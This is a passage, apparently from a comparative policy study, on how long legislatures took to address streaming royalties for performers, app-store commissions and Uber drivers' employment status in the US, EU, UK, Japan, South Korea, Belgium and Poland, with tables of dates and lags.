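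Google, Spotify, Meta, the three largest record companies and Streamz, a Belgian video service, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to strike down parts of the law. In September 2024 the court referred a series of questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Streamz* (C-663/24). According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Additional Remuneration Rights for Online Streaming on Reference to the CJEU*, the challengers argue that Article 18 covers only the contract between a performer and the company that signs her, so it cannot justify a claim against Spotify. They also argue that services would have to pay twice for the same use and would need two agreements instead of one.

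Their best economic argument is that a record company could cancel out a singer's gain from a separate payment by offering her a lower royalty. This is plausible for new contracts but much less so for old ones, which the company cannot change on its own. It hardly applies to session musicians, who have no royalty to cut.

The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, thinks the Belgian law is lawful. It argues that the performers' right to payment gives them part of the existing revenue and need not make a service pay twice. Spanish courts had already rejected the double-payment argument over a similar right for films and television. According to Complete Music Update, Hungary and Spain already have payments of this kind for music streams.

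The European Commission has changed its position more than once. It raised doubts about Belgium's plans in two letters in late 2021, then accepted the principle in July 2022 (Kluwer Copyright Blog, *The Meek Shall Inherit the Earth, From META to STREAMZ*, 2026). At the hearing of 6 and 7 July 2026, it argued that Belgium's law went beyond what EU law allows and interfered with freedom of contract (Newman, *Belgian copyright regime exceeds EU law, EU court told*, 2026).

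Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on 19 November. *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarises his view that a country may separate the right to authorise a use from the right to payment for it, provided that performers remain free to let others use their work for nothing and the rules prevent double payment. Platforms such as YouTube need to pay only for material they have permission to show.

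Szpunar's last condition could matter most. Some collecting societies sell a streaming service one licence that covers several countries, and he thinks a separate Belgian payment makes such licences less attractive. In his view, EU law rules out the Belgian right wherever it prevents such licences. The more services use them, the less of the right would survive, and large services operate across the continent. The opinion does not bind the judges, who had not ruled by early December 2026.

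South Africa's performers have also had to wait. Parliament passed a bill in February 2024 that would give them a fair share of royalties, but in October 2025 it was still awaiting the president's approval while the Constitutional Court considered it.

### Britain's voluntary route and a stalled American bill

In October 2020 a committee of the British House of Commons opened an inquiry into the economics of music streaming. Its report of July 2021 recommended a right to equitable remuneration for streams. The government wanted more evidence first and began a long programme of research and meetings, which its paper *The government's work on music streaming* describes. In December 2021 a private member's bill from Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP on the committee, ran out of time in the Commons. The competition regulator then studied the market and concluded in November 2022 that concentration among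 record companies had not caused the problems artists complained about.

This was an awkward finding for performers, since it suggested that more competition would not raise their pay. A statute still could have. Instead ministers set up a working group of record companies, streaming services and musicians' organisations, which met six times. In July 2025 the record companies announced a set of voluntary principles:

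- ignoring unpaid advances on many contracts from before 2000, so that older artists start to receive royalties
- paying songwriters' expenses or a daily fee when a record company invites them to a writing session (£75 a day at Universal and Warner)
- raising session musicians' fees by 40 per cent for pop and 15 per cent for classical music

The companies expect the three largest of them to deliver "tens of millions of pounds" to creators by 2030, according to the UK government's *New label-led measures to boost income for UK music creators*. Under this package, only older artists gain directly from streams. A session musician gets a better fee on the day but still earns nothing when the track becomes popular. Musicians' groups responded that "much more still needs to be done" (Complete Music Update, *Songwriters to get per diems as part of creator remuneration package*, 2025). The government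 promised to review the results after a year and then decide whether to intervene further. In April 2026, the minister told Parliament in a written answer that monitoring had begun and that this decision was still to come (Murray, *Music*, 2026).

American performers began later and with fewer resources. In 2020 members of a new union, United Musicians and Allied Workers, contacted Rashida Tlaib, a Democratic congresswoman from Detroit. The union spent about three years writing a bill with help from unpaid lawyers, according to BridgeDetroit's *Living Wage for Musicians Act gaining support among lawmakers*. Tlaib introduced it in March 2024 and again in September 2025, when the House sent it to the Judiciary Committee, where it has stalled. It had six sponsors, all Democrats.

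The version now before the U.S. Congress, the *Living Wage for Musicians Act of 2025*, would require streaming services to add a fee of half the subscription price, between $4 and $10, and to pay in a tenth of their other streaming revenue. A non-profit fund would give 90 per cent of the money to featured artists and 10 per cent to session musicians and backing singers, without passing it through record companies. The fund would count no more than a million streams of any recording in a month, which limits how much a hit could earn from it. A song with 50 million monthly streams would count for ten times as much as one with 100,000, instead of 500 times as much.

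Supporters say the bill would give artists at least a penny a play, although it guarantees no such rate. A $12 subscription would bring in a $6 fee, of which $5.40 would go to featured artists, enough to pay a penny each for 540 plays a month, or about 18 a day. Someone who listens more than that would generate less than a penny a play, before accounting for the limit on hits and the money from advertising. The larger difficulty is political, because every subscriber would see the monthly price rise by 50%, and most have never thought about the people who would benefit.

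*Indie Artists May Soon Negotiate Directly with AI, Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) describes a milder bill, which the Recording Academy supports, on how independent musicians negotiate with streaming and AI companies. The first proposal of this kind reached the House in October 2021 and would have exempted small artists and record companies from competition law so that they could bargain together.

### What held the laws up

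Songwriters and performers are both scattered, so that alone cannot explain why only songwriters got an American law. Songwriters had a rich ally in the publishers, who gain when songwriters do and have had a national association since 1917. Performers are closest to the record companies, but a direct payment to performers would probably come out of the record companies' share, so performers who want one have to argue against their own record companies as well as Spotify.

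American performers waited almost 20 years from the first subscription services to the first bill, which fits Olson's theory. But a simpler explanation for part of the wait is that there was little streaming money to fight over before 2016. Streaming was a small business in its first decade, and even combined with digital sales it did not make up most of the recorded music industry's revenue until that year.

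The theory fits American songwriters much less well. Their first bill came after four and a half years, and the law took another twelve to pass. One possible reason for the delay is that existing law was complicated. The licence dated from the age of the player piano, nobody had a complete list of who owned which song, and lawyers disagreed about whether every temporary copy needed a licence. These problems help to explain why the collective took more than two years to open after the Act passed.

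Despite the tangle, the remedy was already known in 2006, when a bill contained the blanket licence that Congress adopted in 2018. The rule that caused the trouble stayed the same in between, which also counts against the idea that technology was moving too fast for legislators. The services' position changed once songwriters and publishers could threaten them with enormous damages. The services then wanted a blanket licence and protection from lawsuits, and they had something to offer in return. The Act passed less than three years after Lowery sued. The industry's agreement therefore seems to have mattered more than the technical difficulty, although streaming revenue was growing quickly in the same years and may have pushed everyone towards a deal anyway.

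Belgium is the main evidence against the view that scattered claimants must wait a long time. Its performers got a law within about eleven years of Spotify's arrival, over the objections of nearly every large company involved. An EU directive had obliged parliament to legislate on performers' pay, and collecting societies represented performers without depending on volunteers. The American Act, which had the companies' agreement, produced payments in two and a half years, while the Belgian law, which did not, is still in court after almost four and a half. Two cases are too few for a rule, but they suggest that a legislature can postpone the fight with the companies until after a law passes, but cannot avoid it.

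Britain reached an agreement without passing a law. The record companies could accept the principles because doing so cost them much less than giving up a permanent share of every stream would have, and the promised review gave ministers a reason not to legislate in the meantime.

### The dates

The launch in the table is that of the first subscription service, except in Belgium, where smaller services may have opened before Spotify. Spotify's arrival is a useful second starting point because it is the same event in every country.

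| Claimants | Launch | First inquiry or bill | Enactment | First effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US songwriters | December 2001 (Spotify: July 2011) | June 2006 | 11 October 2018 | 1 January 2021; first payments in April 2021 |
| Belgian performers | November 2011 (Spotify) | September 2016 | 19 June 2022 | August 2022 on paper; no reported payment |
| US performers | December 2001 (Spotify: July 2011) | October 2021 | none | none |
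| UK performers | May 2004 (Spotify: October 2008) | October 2020 | none | none |

The lags below, in years, run to early December 2026 for the open cases, which carry the words "more than".

| Claimants | Launch to law | Spotify's arrival to law | Inquiry to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| US songwriters | 16.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Belgian performers | 10.6 | 10.6 | 5.8 |
| US performers | about 25 so far | more than 15 | more than 5 |
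| UK performers | more than 22 | more than 18 | more than 6 |

Two of the inquiry dates are open to argument. The Copyright Office asked in 2001 whether the mechanical licence covered streaming, but it did so at the record companies' request and was not examining songwriters' pay. Counting from 2001 would add about five years to the songwriters' lag. The Belgian date, September 2016, is when the European Commission proposed the directive. Counting from the Belgian government's own draft, in 2021, would cut the lag to less than a year.

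## App stores: does one country's law speed up the next?

Belgium's parliament acted on performers' pay partly because an EU directive required it to. South Korea and Japan regulated app stores without a directive requiring it, South Korea before the EU passed its own law and Japan after. App stores are a good test of whether legislatures copy one another, because Apple opened the same store on nearly the same terms in dozens of countries within about eighteen months.

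### The commission and the rules that protected it

Apple opened the App Store in July 2008 and kept 30 per cent of every sale. Google took the same share in the Android store it opened later that year. From 2009 developers could also sell things inside an app, such as extra lives in a game, and Apple required them to take payment for digital goods through its own system. Apple exempts physical goods and services, so it takes no commission on an Uber ride.

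Card processors charge roughly 3 or 4 per cent, so developers had a strong reason to bypass Apple's payment system. Apple did not let them add another payment button to an app, or tell customers inside the app that the same thing cost less on a website. Lawyers call the second restriction an anti-steering rule. Apple also barred rival app stores from the iPhone.

Customers bore part of the cost. For several years Spotify charged $12.99 a month to people who subscribed through its iPhone app and $9.99 to those who used its website. Apple took $3.90 of the higher price, which left Spotify with $9.09, 90 cents less than it charged on the website. The anti-steering rule kept Spotify from mentioning the lower price in the app. Apple's own music service paid no commission. A small game studio that could not raise its prices bore the whole 30 per cent.

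In Olson's terms, most developers are like the songwriters, with too little at stake to pay for a campaign, but a few are like the music publishers. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, had so much to gain that it fought Apple in court largely at its own expense. Its chief executive has put the legal bill above $100 million. Every small developer stood to benefit without contributing.

### Four laws in three years

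South Korea acted first. In 2020 Google was preparing to make its payment system compulsory for all digital sales in its store, after previously enforcing the rule mainly on games. Members of the National Assembly introduced bills that summer, and on 31 August 2021 the Assembly barred large app stores from forcing developers to use a particular payment system. The law did not limit commissions, and Apple let Korean developers use other payment systems but charged them a 26 per cent commission on those sales. In October 2023 the communications regulator proposed fines of 68 billion won (about $50 million) on Google and Apple, but two years later it had not imposed them.

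The European Union adopted the Digital Markets Act in September 2022. It requires companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers" to allow rival app stores and other payment systems, and to let developers tell customers about cheaper offers. The Commission named the first six gatekeepers in September 2023, and their duties began in March 2024.

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act followed in May 2024. Under the Act, the competition regulator designates a company and then writes requirements for it, instead of applying a statutory list of duties for app stores. The platforms publicly supported this approach. The regulator designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms in October 2025. The changes it announced the following February covered matters such as how the two companies review and rank apps, but not the commission.

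Japan's parliament passed a law on smartphone software in June 2024, and it took full effect on 18 December 2025. It is much narrower than the EU act and in practice covers two companies. A Japanese market study had found that Apple controlled all app distribution on iPhones and Google 97.4 per cent of it on Android phones. MacRumors' *Japan App Store Gets Alternative Marketplaces, Third-Party Payments and More* reports that Apple worked with the Japanese regulators and prefers their law to the EU's, partly because Apple may refuse other companies access to iPhone features if that would endanger privacy or security.

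Apple has fought the EU act much harder, with little success so far. In July 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to the gatekeeper designation, MacRumors reported. Two weeks later the Commission fined Google €890 million, partly over its app store.

### Tracing the spread

Studies of how laws spread usually record only the date on which each country adopted one. A country that drafts a law and abandons it then looks the same as a country that never considered one. Jiravuttipong avoids this by dividing the process into five stages:

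1. a minister or regulator announces that new rules are coming
2. an expert group studies the market and makes recommendations
3. the government or legislators publish a draft
4. companies and the public comment on it
5. the law is in force and officials apply it

The study follows rules for many kinds of platform, including app stores, in nine jurisdictions, mainly between 2020 and 2025. The EU, Britain and Japan reached the last stage. Australia had a proposal, and Brazil had two bills before its Congress. The study lists the drafts in India, South Korea and the United States as withdrawn. South Africa relied on orders from a market inquiry instead of a new law. The withdrawn South Korean draft was a later and much broader bill than the country's 2021 app-store law, which is still in force.

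Countries that borrowed from the EU model also changed it, usually by making it stricter. The EU act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper only if, among other things, it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and either annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion there or a market value of at least €75 billion. India, with 1.4 billion people, drafted a bill that could have covered a company with 10 million users and about $480 million of turnover in the country. Lower thresholds bring in domestic companies, which then join foreign ones in opposing the bill.

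Jiravuttipong (2026), in *International Regulatory Developments*, concludes that narrow laws on particular services have passed while broad ones have done badly. Japan's law and Korea's 2021 law fit that pattern. The British act fits it less well because it can apply to almost any large digital business, though the regulator has so far used it narrowly. The EU act, the model for the rest, is also broad.

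All nine jurisdictions had at least begun some reform, so the study cannot show how often countries do nothing. One exception, mentioned in passing, is Taiwan, whose competition authority considered rules of this kind and decided in 2023 that they were premature.

### Two different kinds of speed

To say that one country's law speeds up the next is to claim both that other countries act soon after the first and that they need less time to write their laws.

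For thirteen years after the App Store opened, no country had a law against its payment rule, and then four passed laws covering it in less than three years. This timing does not prove that they copied one another, because the countries had also begun studying the problem at about the same time. The British government set up an expert panel on digital competition in September 2018. Japan's competition authority began a survey of app stores and online marketplaces in January 2019, the European Commission began work on its framework early that year, and a committee of the US House of Representatives opened an investigation in June. There was no law to copy yet, and they were all responding to the same companies and similar complaints.

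A first law can also slow the next one down. In April 2024 the congressman in charge of Brazil's first platform bill reported little progress and said he wanted to see how the EU act worked. Here the chance to learn from results elsewhere was a reason to wait, although the traditional account of diffusion treats such learning as a reason to adopt a law.

The second claim looks strong if the clock starts when a bill appears. The EU act took 21 months from proposal to adoption, the British act 13 months and the Japanese law about seven weeks. Yet Japan had done most of the work beforehand, in years of market studies and consultations, and governments there rarely send parliament a bill that they have not already settled with those affected. Counting from the first inquiry reverses the order:

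| Law, in order of enactment | First inquiry or bill to law | Published bill to law |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2021 | about 1 year | about 1 year |
| European Union, 2022 | about 3.5 years | 21 months |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 5.7 years | 13 months |
| Japan, 2024 | 5.4 years | 7 weeks |

The first country was the quickest, and the two that could have learned most from the others were the slowest. Jiravuttipong finds that later countries moved faster, but that finding concerns broad bills modelled on the EU act. India is the clearest example. Its government had a draft bill a year after appointing a committee in February 2023, whereas the Commission took nearly two years from announcement to draft. India then withdrew its bill. A template seems to help a country draft a bill quickly, but there is no sign in these cases that it helps pass one.

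Comparing the time from launch to law cannot settle the question either. The App Store opened in all four places within about a year and a half, so those that legislated later were almost bound to have longer lags, even if they copied the first law. Answering the question would require knowing how long Japan would have taken if Europe had done nothing, which nobody can observe.

### Pressure from Washington

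American officials have followed up unevenly on the tariff threats President Trump made in February 2025. The US trade representative's 2025 report on trade barriers singled out South Korea's broad draft, although that draft would probably have covered two Korean companies as well. In December 2025 the trade representative's office cancelled an annual meeting with South Korea because of the country's digital proposals. The 2025 report left out Japan's law, although that law applies only to two American companies. Jiravuttipong could not establish why.

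Trade pressure probably did not stop the Korean bill, which stalled months before Trump returned to office. The Korea Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, proposed it in December 2023, when the government wanted the votes of shopkeepers and taxi drivers who resented the big platforms. A data centre fire in 2022 had added to the resentment by cutting off the messaging, taxi and payment services of Kakao, a Korean company. Kakao and its rival Naver lobbied against the bill, as did the US Chamber of Commerce. The bill stalled after the governing party lost the election of April 2024.

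India's draft law also failed largely for domestic reasons. Large Indian companies such as Reliance Jio supported tougher rules, but start-up founders were divided, and American think tanks argued that the law would deter investment. By July 2025 the government was considering a new market study before trying again.

Washington's influence may matter more for whether such bills are revived. *US bill targets foreign officials over alleged discrimination against American firms* (Nam, 2026) describes a bill introduced in July 2026 that could bar officials accused of such discrimination from entering the United States. Its leading example is South Korea's treatment of Coupang, an online retailer with an American parent company. In the same month, South Korea's trade minister spent four days in Washington, where he assured Google, Apple and others that Korean digital law did not discriminate against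 any country or company, according to *美 301조 후속조치 앞두고…여한구, 워싱턴서 '통상 외교전'* (박, 2026). The Trump administration was about to announce the results of an investigation under Section 301, the American law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices.

Some figures support the American complaint. Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim (2026), in *South Korea’s Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators*, calculated that between 2016 and 2025 the average Korean competition fine on an American company was 21 times the average fine on a Korean one. But 87 per cent of the American total came from cases about abuse of a dominant position, which naturally involve very large companies. Without those cases, the ratio falls to three. Even that gap could reflect company size as much as bias. The think tank that published the study, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, also campaigns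 against similar rules in the United States.

The Korean debate continues. On 2 November 2026 the Computer and Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, published its *Letter to USTR on Pending Korean Legislation*, addressed to the US Trade Representative. The US government has also pressed Canada over its news law.

### In the United States, a judge went first

Congress has been considering the issue for as long as any other legislature. The main bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would stop the largest platforms from favouring their own services or making businesses buy one service to get access to another. Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) reports that a House committee approved one version by 24 votes to 20 in 2021, and a Senate committee approved another in 2022 but never took up the 2023 version. Senators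 Charles Grassley and Amy Klobuchar introduced a new version in June 2026 that would apply only to companies with average annual revenue of at least $175 billion.

Other bills deal with app stores directly. The Open App Markets Act cleared a Senate committee by 20 votes to 2 in February 2022 but went no further. In May 2025, Representative Kat Cammack introduced the App Store Freedom Act, which would require Apple to allow rival app stores (MacDailyNews, *U.S. Rep introduces bill that would force Apple to allow third-party app*, 2025). Among the states, North Dakota's Senate voted down a bill in 2021, and Arizona's House passed one that its Senate never voted on.

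Opponents of the 2026 bill argue that existing competition law can deal with such problems, and the Epic case partly supports them. In August 2020 Epic added its own payment option to *Fortnite* in breach of Apple's rules, Apple removed the game, and Epic sued. In September 2021 the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, rejected nearly all of Epic's claims, including the claim that Apple was an illegal monopolist. But she found that the anti-steering rule broke California's unfair competition law, and ordered Apple to let developers link to other ways of paying.

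Appeals delayed the order until January 2024. Apple then allowed links but charged 27 per cent on what customers bought through them. If a card processor charged 4 per cent, for example, a developer would keep $6.90 of a $10 sale made through a link, compared with $7 if the customer paid through Apple, so few developers had any reason to use links. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt for defying her order and forbade any commission on such purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but held that Apple might be entitled to charge something.

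The dispute is now before the Supreme Court, where Apple argues that a court should not punish it for breaking the "spirit" of an order (Law360, *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*). In August the justices briefly paused the lower-court proceedings (Law360, *Apple Gets Brief Pause In App Store Case From High Court*). In November, 32 states and D.C., led by Utah, backed Epic, as did Spotify and Microsoft (Levytam 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). Argument is scheduled for January 11, 2027 (Supreme Court calendar, *For the Session Beginning January 11, 2027*).

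The American lawsuit against Apple took four years and eight months to produce an order that saved developers money. The EU needed about five years to get from its first inquiry to enforceable duties, so the American court was no slower than a legislature. But the court's order is more fragile because it rests on one state's law and one judge's finding. A Supreme Court ruling for Apple could undo much of it without a legislative vote.

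### What a developer keeps from $10 in Japan

Before December 2025 a large developer kept $7 of a $10 sale to a Japanese customer. Apple's new fees depend on how the customer pays. The table covers developers on the standard rate and again uses an assumed charge of 4 per cent for an outside processor. The last row shows the American court order of April 2025 for comparison.

| How the customer pays | Apple | Processor | Developer keeps |
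|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law: Apple's payment system | $3.00 | none | $7.00 |
| Japan: Apple's payment system | $2.60 | none | $7.40 |
| Japan: another system inside the app | $2.10 | $0.40 | $7.50 |
| Japan: link to a website | $1.50 | $0.40 | $8.10 |
| Japan: app from a rival store | $0.50 | $0.40 | $9.10, less the rival store's fee |
| US: link to a website, April 2025 order | none | $0.40 | $9.60 |

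The law ended the rule that had caused the complaints, and Japanese developers can now use any payment system. But a developer who switches gains only 10 cents over one who stays with Apple. Apple still charges developers who switch 21 per cent for use of the store, so they save only the difference between Apple's 5 per cent processing fee and the new processor's price.

Developers keep more of a sale made through a link to their website, but only if customers follow the link. Japanese developers who offer another way to pay must show Apple's payment button beside it, at least as prominently. If one customer in five follows the link, the developer receives an average of $7.54 on a $10 purchase. A discount could attract more customers, but a developer that charges $9 on its website keeps only $7.29 after both fees, which is less than it gets from a $10 sale through Apple. It can cut the price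 by about 86 cents before it earns less than it would through Apple.

Small developers gain even less. On a $10 sale, those on Apple's reduced rate still keep $8.50 if the customer pays through Apple, as they did before the law, and $8.60 if the customer uses another payment system or a link. In South Korea, where Apple charges 26 per cent when a developer uses another system, a large developer paying a processor 4 per cent keeps $7, the same as before.

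These figures cover only money. Developers that take their own payments also learn who their customers are and can handle refunds themselves, which some value highly. Rival stores may push fees down over time, but they must first persuade iPhone owners to install them. Apple's standard fee in its own EU store fell to 26 per cent in October 2026, four years after the EU act passed.

### The dates

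The EU date for the first inquiry comes from Jiravuttipong. South Korea's launch date is the month the iPhone went on sale there. The American order is in brackets because it is a court ruling.

| Jurisdiction | Launch | First inquiry or bill | Enactment | First effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | November 2009 | mid-2020 | 31 August 2021 | 14 September 2021 |
| European Union | July 2008 | early 2019 | 14 September 2022 | 7 March 2024 |
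| United Kingdom | July 2008 | September 2018 | 24 May 2024 | October 2025 (first designations) |
| Japan | July 2008 | January 2019 | 12 June 2024 | 18 December 2025 |
| United States | July 2008 | June 2019 | none | none (court order, April 2025) |

In years, to early December 2026 for the open case:

| Jurisdiction | Launch to law | Inquiry to law | Law to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 11.8 | about 1 | under 0.1 |
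| European Union | 14.2 | about 3.5 | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | 15.9 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Japan | 15.9 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| United States | more than 18 | more than 7 | none |

Britain's inquiry-to-law lag falls to 3.2 years if counted from March 2021, when the competition regulator opened a case specifically about the App Store. The EU in 2019 and Japan in 2020 also passed laws requiring platforms to explain their terms to the businesses that use them. Counting those laws as corrections would shorten the launch-to-law lags to about 11 years for the EU and about 12 for Japan. They are left out here because they did not change the commission or the payment rule.

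## Ride-hailing pay: do companies produce the delay?

Apple fought the European Union's app-store law in court but worked with Japan's regulators on a milder one. Uber has also fought some laws and helped write others. It has done this in dozens of places since 2010, so ride-hailing is a good case for studying how much of a legislature's delay a company can cause. Drivers complain about low pay, but the argument in parliaments and courts has mostly been about whether drivers are Uber's employees.

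### Why pay depends on employment status

In most rich countries an employee has a right to a minimum wage, paid leave and insurance against injury at work. An independent contractor, who runs their own business, has few of these rights and bears the costs of the work. Uber has treated its drivers as contractors almost everywhere. It pays them for trips but not for the time they spend waiting, and they pay for the car and fuel.

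Waiting time matters most to the company. Passengers want a car within a few minutes, which requires idle drivers nearby. If Uber had to pay a minimum wage for idle time, it would have a reason to limit how many drivers could log on. If it pays only for trips, an extra driver costs it almost nothing, and all the drivers in the area split the same pool of fares.

Employment status also affects bargaining power. American employees may form a union and negotiate together, but competition law treats contractors as separate businesses, so they risk a price-fixing case if they agree on a price.

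A driver who wants an employee's rights normally has to sue and prove that the company controls the work. Under a presumption of employment, the law treats the driver as an employee unless the company proves otherwise. The company may still succeed, for example if drivers really do set their own prices and build up their own customers. But weak or missing evidence now counts against the company, which holds most of the records.

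### How a company can slow a state down

Poland is the best-documented example. Uber arrived there in 2014, when Polish law already required taxi drivers to have a licence. The company registered its Polish business first as an advertising intermediary and a few weeks later as a consultancy, and said that it did not provide transport. Mazur and Serafin studied what happened next using court hearings in Kraków, interviews, parliamentary debates and press coverage.

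City officials in Kraków ordered rides through the app to fine unlicensed drivers. Uber deactivated the officials' accounts and restricted their credit cards, and their small agency had to obtain new ones. On Uber's advice, drivers refused to pay the fines and went to court with lawyers whom Uber had hired. The lawyers would try to have the judge ask Uber Poland whether the driver had received the fare. The judge would adjourn for several weeks, and Uber Poland would reply that it was only an advertising company. One judge refused the request because its only purpose was to prolong the trial.

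In September 2017 the infrastructure ministry proposed a new law. Uber agreed that Poland needed one but used the pacing problem as an argument for delay, warning that technology was changing so fast that rigid rules would soon be obsolete. Two deputy prime ministers also resisted the ministry's plans, and in October 2018 the American ambassador wrote to the minister to object to a revised draft. Parliament passed a weaker law in April 2019, without the exam that cities could previously require of drivers. Companies got 90 days before the law took effect, instead of the 30 first proposed. Uber complied in September 2020, after a pandemic law had postponed the deadline. By Uber's count, the number of people who had used its app in Poland rose from 350,000 in late 2016 to 4.5 million in 2021.

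Those extra users added to Uber's platform power. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen 2019) describes how the company used that power elsewhere. When American cities proposed rules it opposed, Uber often added a button to its app that let passengers complain to the city government. By 2017 its terms of service allowed it to contact users about elections and ballots. This power depends on users who can vote where the rules are made. Uber's passengers mostly live in the city that regulates it, while Airbnb's guests live elsewhere, which helps to explain why many mayors have been stricter with Airbnb.

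Passengers' loyalty to ride-hailing platforms has limits. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions shifted the debate from cheap rides to whether Uber drivers paid the taxes that fund the welfare state. A union's comic videos on the subject drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber left Denmark in 2017. Culpepper and Thelen expect restraints imposed by courts and competition authorities to last longer than those imposed by legislatures, because courts and competition authorities depend less on public opinion.

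This evidence shows that a company can lengthen a delay, but not by how much. Mazur and Serafin chose a country where Uber had grown quickly despite hostile laws, and they call for research on places where stalling failed. Politicians with their own aims also caused some of the Polish delay. One of the two deputy prime ministers had tried to deregulate taxis in 2012 and given up after taxi drivers protested. Culpepper and Thelen's argument is mainly conceptual, and they illustrate it with cases rather than test it systematically.

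The Polish law also dealt with licences, not pay. It came about five years after Uber arrived, sooner than any of the pay laws below. One likely reason is that the taxi trade was already organised and stood to lose from unlicensed competition, whereas Uber's drivers had no such organisation.

### California passes a law and voters undo it

California's first attempt to help drivers was a bill of early 2016 that would have let gig workers bargain collectively. Its author, Assemblywoman Lorena Gonzalez, withdrew it that spring because of doubts about competition law. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court, in a case about a delivery company, adopted a strict presumption of employment known as the ABC test. Gonzalez's Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5) put the test into statute in September 2019. A worker is a contractor only if the company proves three things:

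- the worker is free from the company's control
- the work lies outside the company's usual business
- the worker has an independent business of the same kind

The condition about usual business is the hardest for Uber to meet, since the company is known for carrying passengers. AB 5 took effect in January 2020. Uber's chief legal officer had already announced that the company would not automatically reclassify its drivers, and California sued Uber and Lyft, its main American rival. In October 2020 an appeal court ordered both companies to stop misclassifying drivers as contractors.

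Less than two weeks later, voters approved Proposition 22, a ballot initiative funded by the companies, with 58.6 per cent of the vote. It made app-based drivers contractors as long as they could choose their hours, refuse trips and work for competitors. In return, the companies had to provide minimum pay, accident insurance and, for drivers who worked enough hours, money towards health insurance. Mazur and Serafin report that Uber alone spent $57 million on the campaign and promoted it through its app.

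Suppose a driver was online for an hour in 2021, when the minimum wage at large Californian companies was $14. The driver spent 40 minutes on trips, counting from when each one was accepted, and drove 18 miles, 14 of them on trips. An employee would have been entitled to $14 plus the cost of running the car, which comes to $10.08 at the US tax authority's standard rate of 56 cents a mile, for a total of $24.08. Under Proposition 22, the minimum was 120 per cent of the minimum wage for the 40 minutes ($11.20) plus 30 cents for each of the 14 miles ($4.20), for a total of $15.40, or $8.68 less. Both totals are minimums, so a driver who already earned more than $24.08 in fares would have gained nothing from either.

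The initiative is also very hard to change. The legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths vote in each house (70 of 80 Assembly members and 35 of 40 senators), and only in ways that further its purpose. Under its terms, changing the drivers' status does not further that purpose, so in practice only another public vote can make them employees.

Drivers and the Service Employees International Union sued in 2021. The trial judge struck down the whole initiative, and an appeal court restored most of it in 2023. In *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024), the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld its central rule because the constitution lets voters as well as legislators make law on compensation for injured workers. The court left open whether the legislature could later bring drivers back into workers' compensation. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop.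 22, defers judgment on another* (2024) describes this as leaving the next move to the legislature.

Drivers gained more from the 2023 ruling than from the 2024 one. Proposition 22 had treated any law that let an organisation represent drivers as an amendment, which would have required the seven-eighths vote. The appeal court struck out that clause, so the legislature could then pass a bargaining law without that vote.

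Under Assembly Bill 1340, which California's governor signed on 3 October 2025, ride-hailing drivers remain contractors but may form a union and negotiate pay. The California Governor's Office (2025) put the number of drivers at more than 800,000. Uber and Lyft agreed to the law in a deal. In exchange, the state significantly cut the accident insurance that the companies must carry, according to LexisNexis' *CA's New Rideshare Driver Unionization Law* (2025). Voters in Massachusetts had approved a similar right to bargain a year earlier.

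In September, Leathley (2026) reported in *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* that the state labour board had since recognised the California Gig Workers Union as the drivers' representative. In *CA Rideshare Drivers Are Set for Union Certification*, Kreidler (2026) doubts that a contract will follow soon, because unionised workers at Amazon and Starbucks still have no first contract.

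The length of California's delay depends on whether it is measured to the first law or to the first law that lasted. The legislature passed AB 5 in 2019, 9.3 years after Uber's launch. AB 5 was a correction by any reasonable definition, and for most of 2020 it placed an enforceable duty on Uber, but the company never employed its drivers under it. Drivers waited until 2025, 15.3 years after the launch, for a law that lasted, and by then they had obtained roughly what the 2016 bill would have given them. Restarting the count at the 2020 vote would be misleading, because drivers had already been waiting for ten years.

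### Two waits in the European Union

The Digital Markets Act, the EU's main law on app stores, is a regulation, so it binds companies directly. A directive requires each of the 27 member states to pass a law that achieves a common result. Until a state has done so, a driver there generally cannot rely on the directive in a case against Uber. Drivers therefore have to wait for the EU to adopt a directive and then for their own parliament to pass a law.

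The European Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021. The draft listed five signs that a company controls a worker, such as setting the worker's pay, and any two would have triggered a presumption of employment. National governments could not agree on the list, so the final version leaves each state to decide which facts trigger the presumption. The Council, where national governments vote, adopted it on 14 October 2024. No government voted against it and only Germany abstained, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), a personal blog.

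Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia passed their own laws by the EU's deadline of 2 December 2026 (Haász (2026), on the Hungarian news site 444). About ten other EU states had finished consulting or published plans. Eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline (Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Unions fear that some governments will use the new laws to weaken workers' existing protections (Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

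Penalties for missing a directive's deadline come slowly. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million over a whistleblower directive that had been due in December 2021. Thoughts of a European goes too far in arguing that this system lets any government undo a shared decision by doing nothing, since a late state must still comply eventually, and some states, such as Malta and Cyprus, already have laws that give platform workers employment status. But without a German law, a directive changes very little for a driver in Berlin.

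Most of this second delay, past the directive's deadline, is probably due to the ordinary slowness of national governments and parliaments, which would exist even if Uber had supported the directive. The companies did lobby against it, but governments are also late with directives that no platform opposes. The same court has fined Spain, Belgium and Ireland over a directive on parental leave and other family rights.

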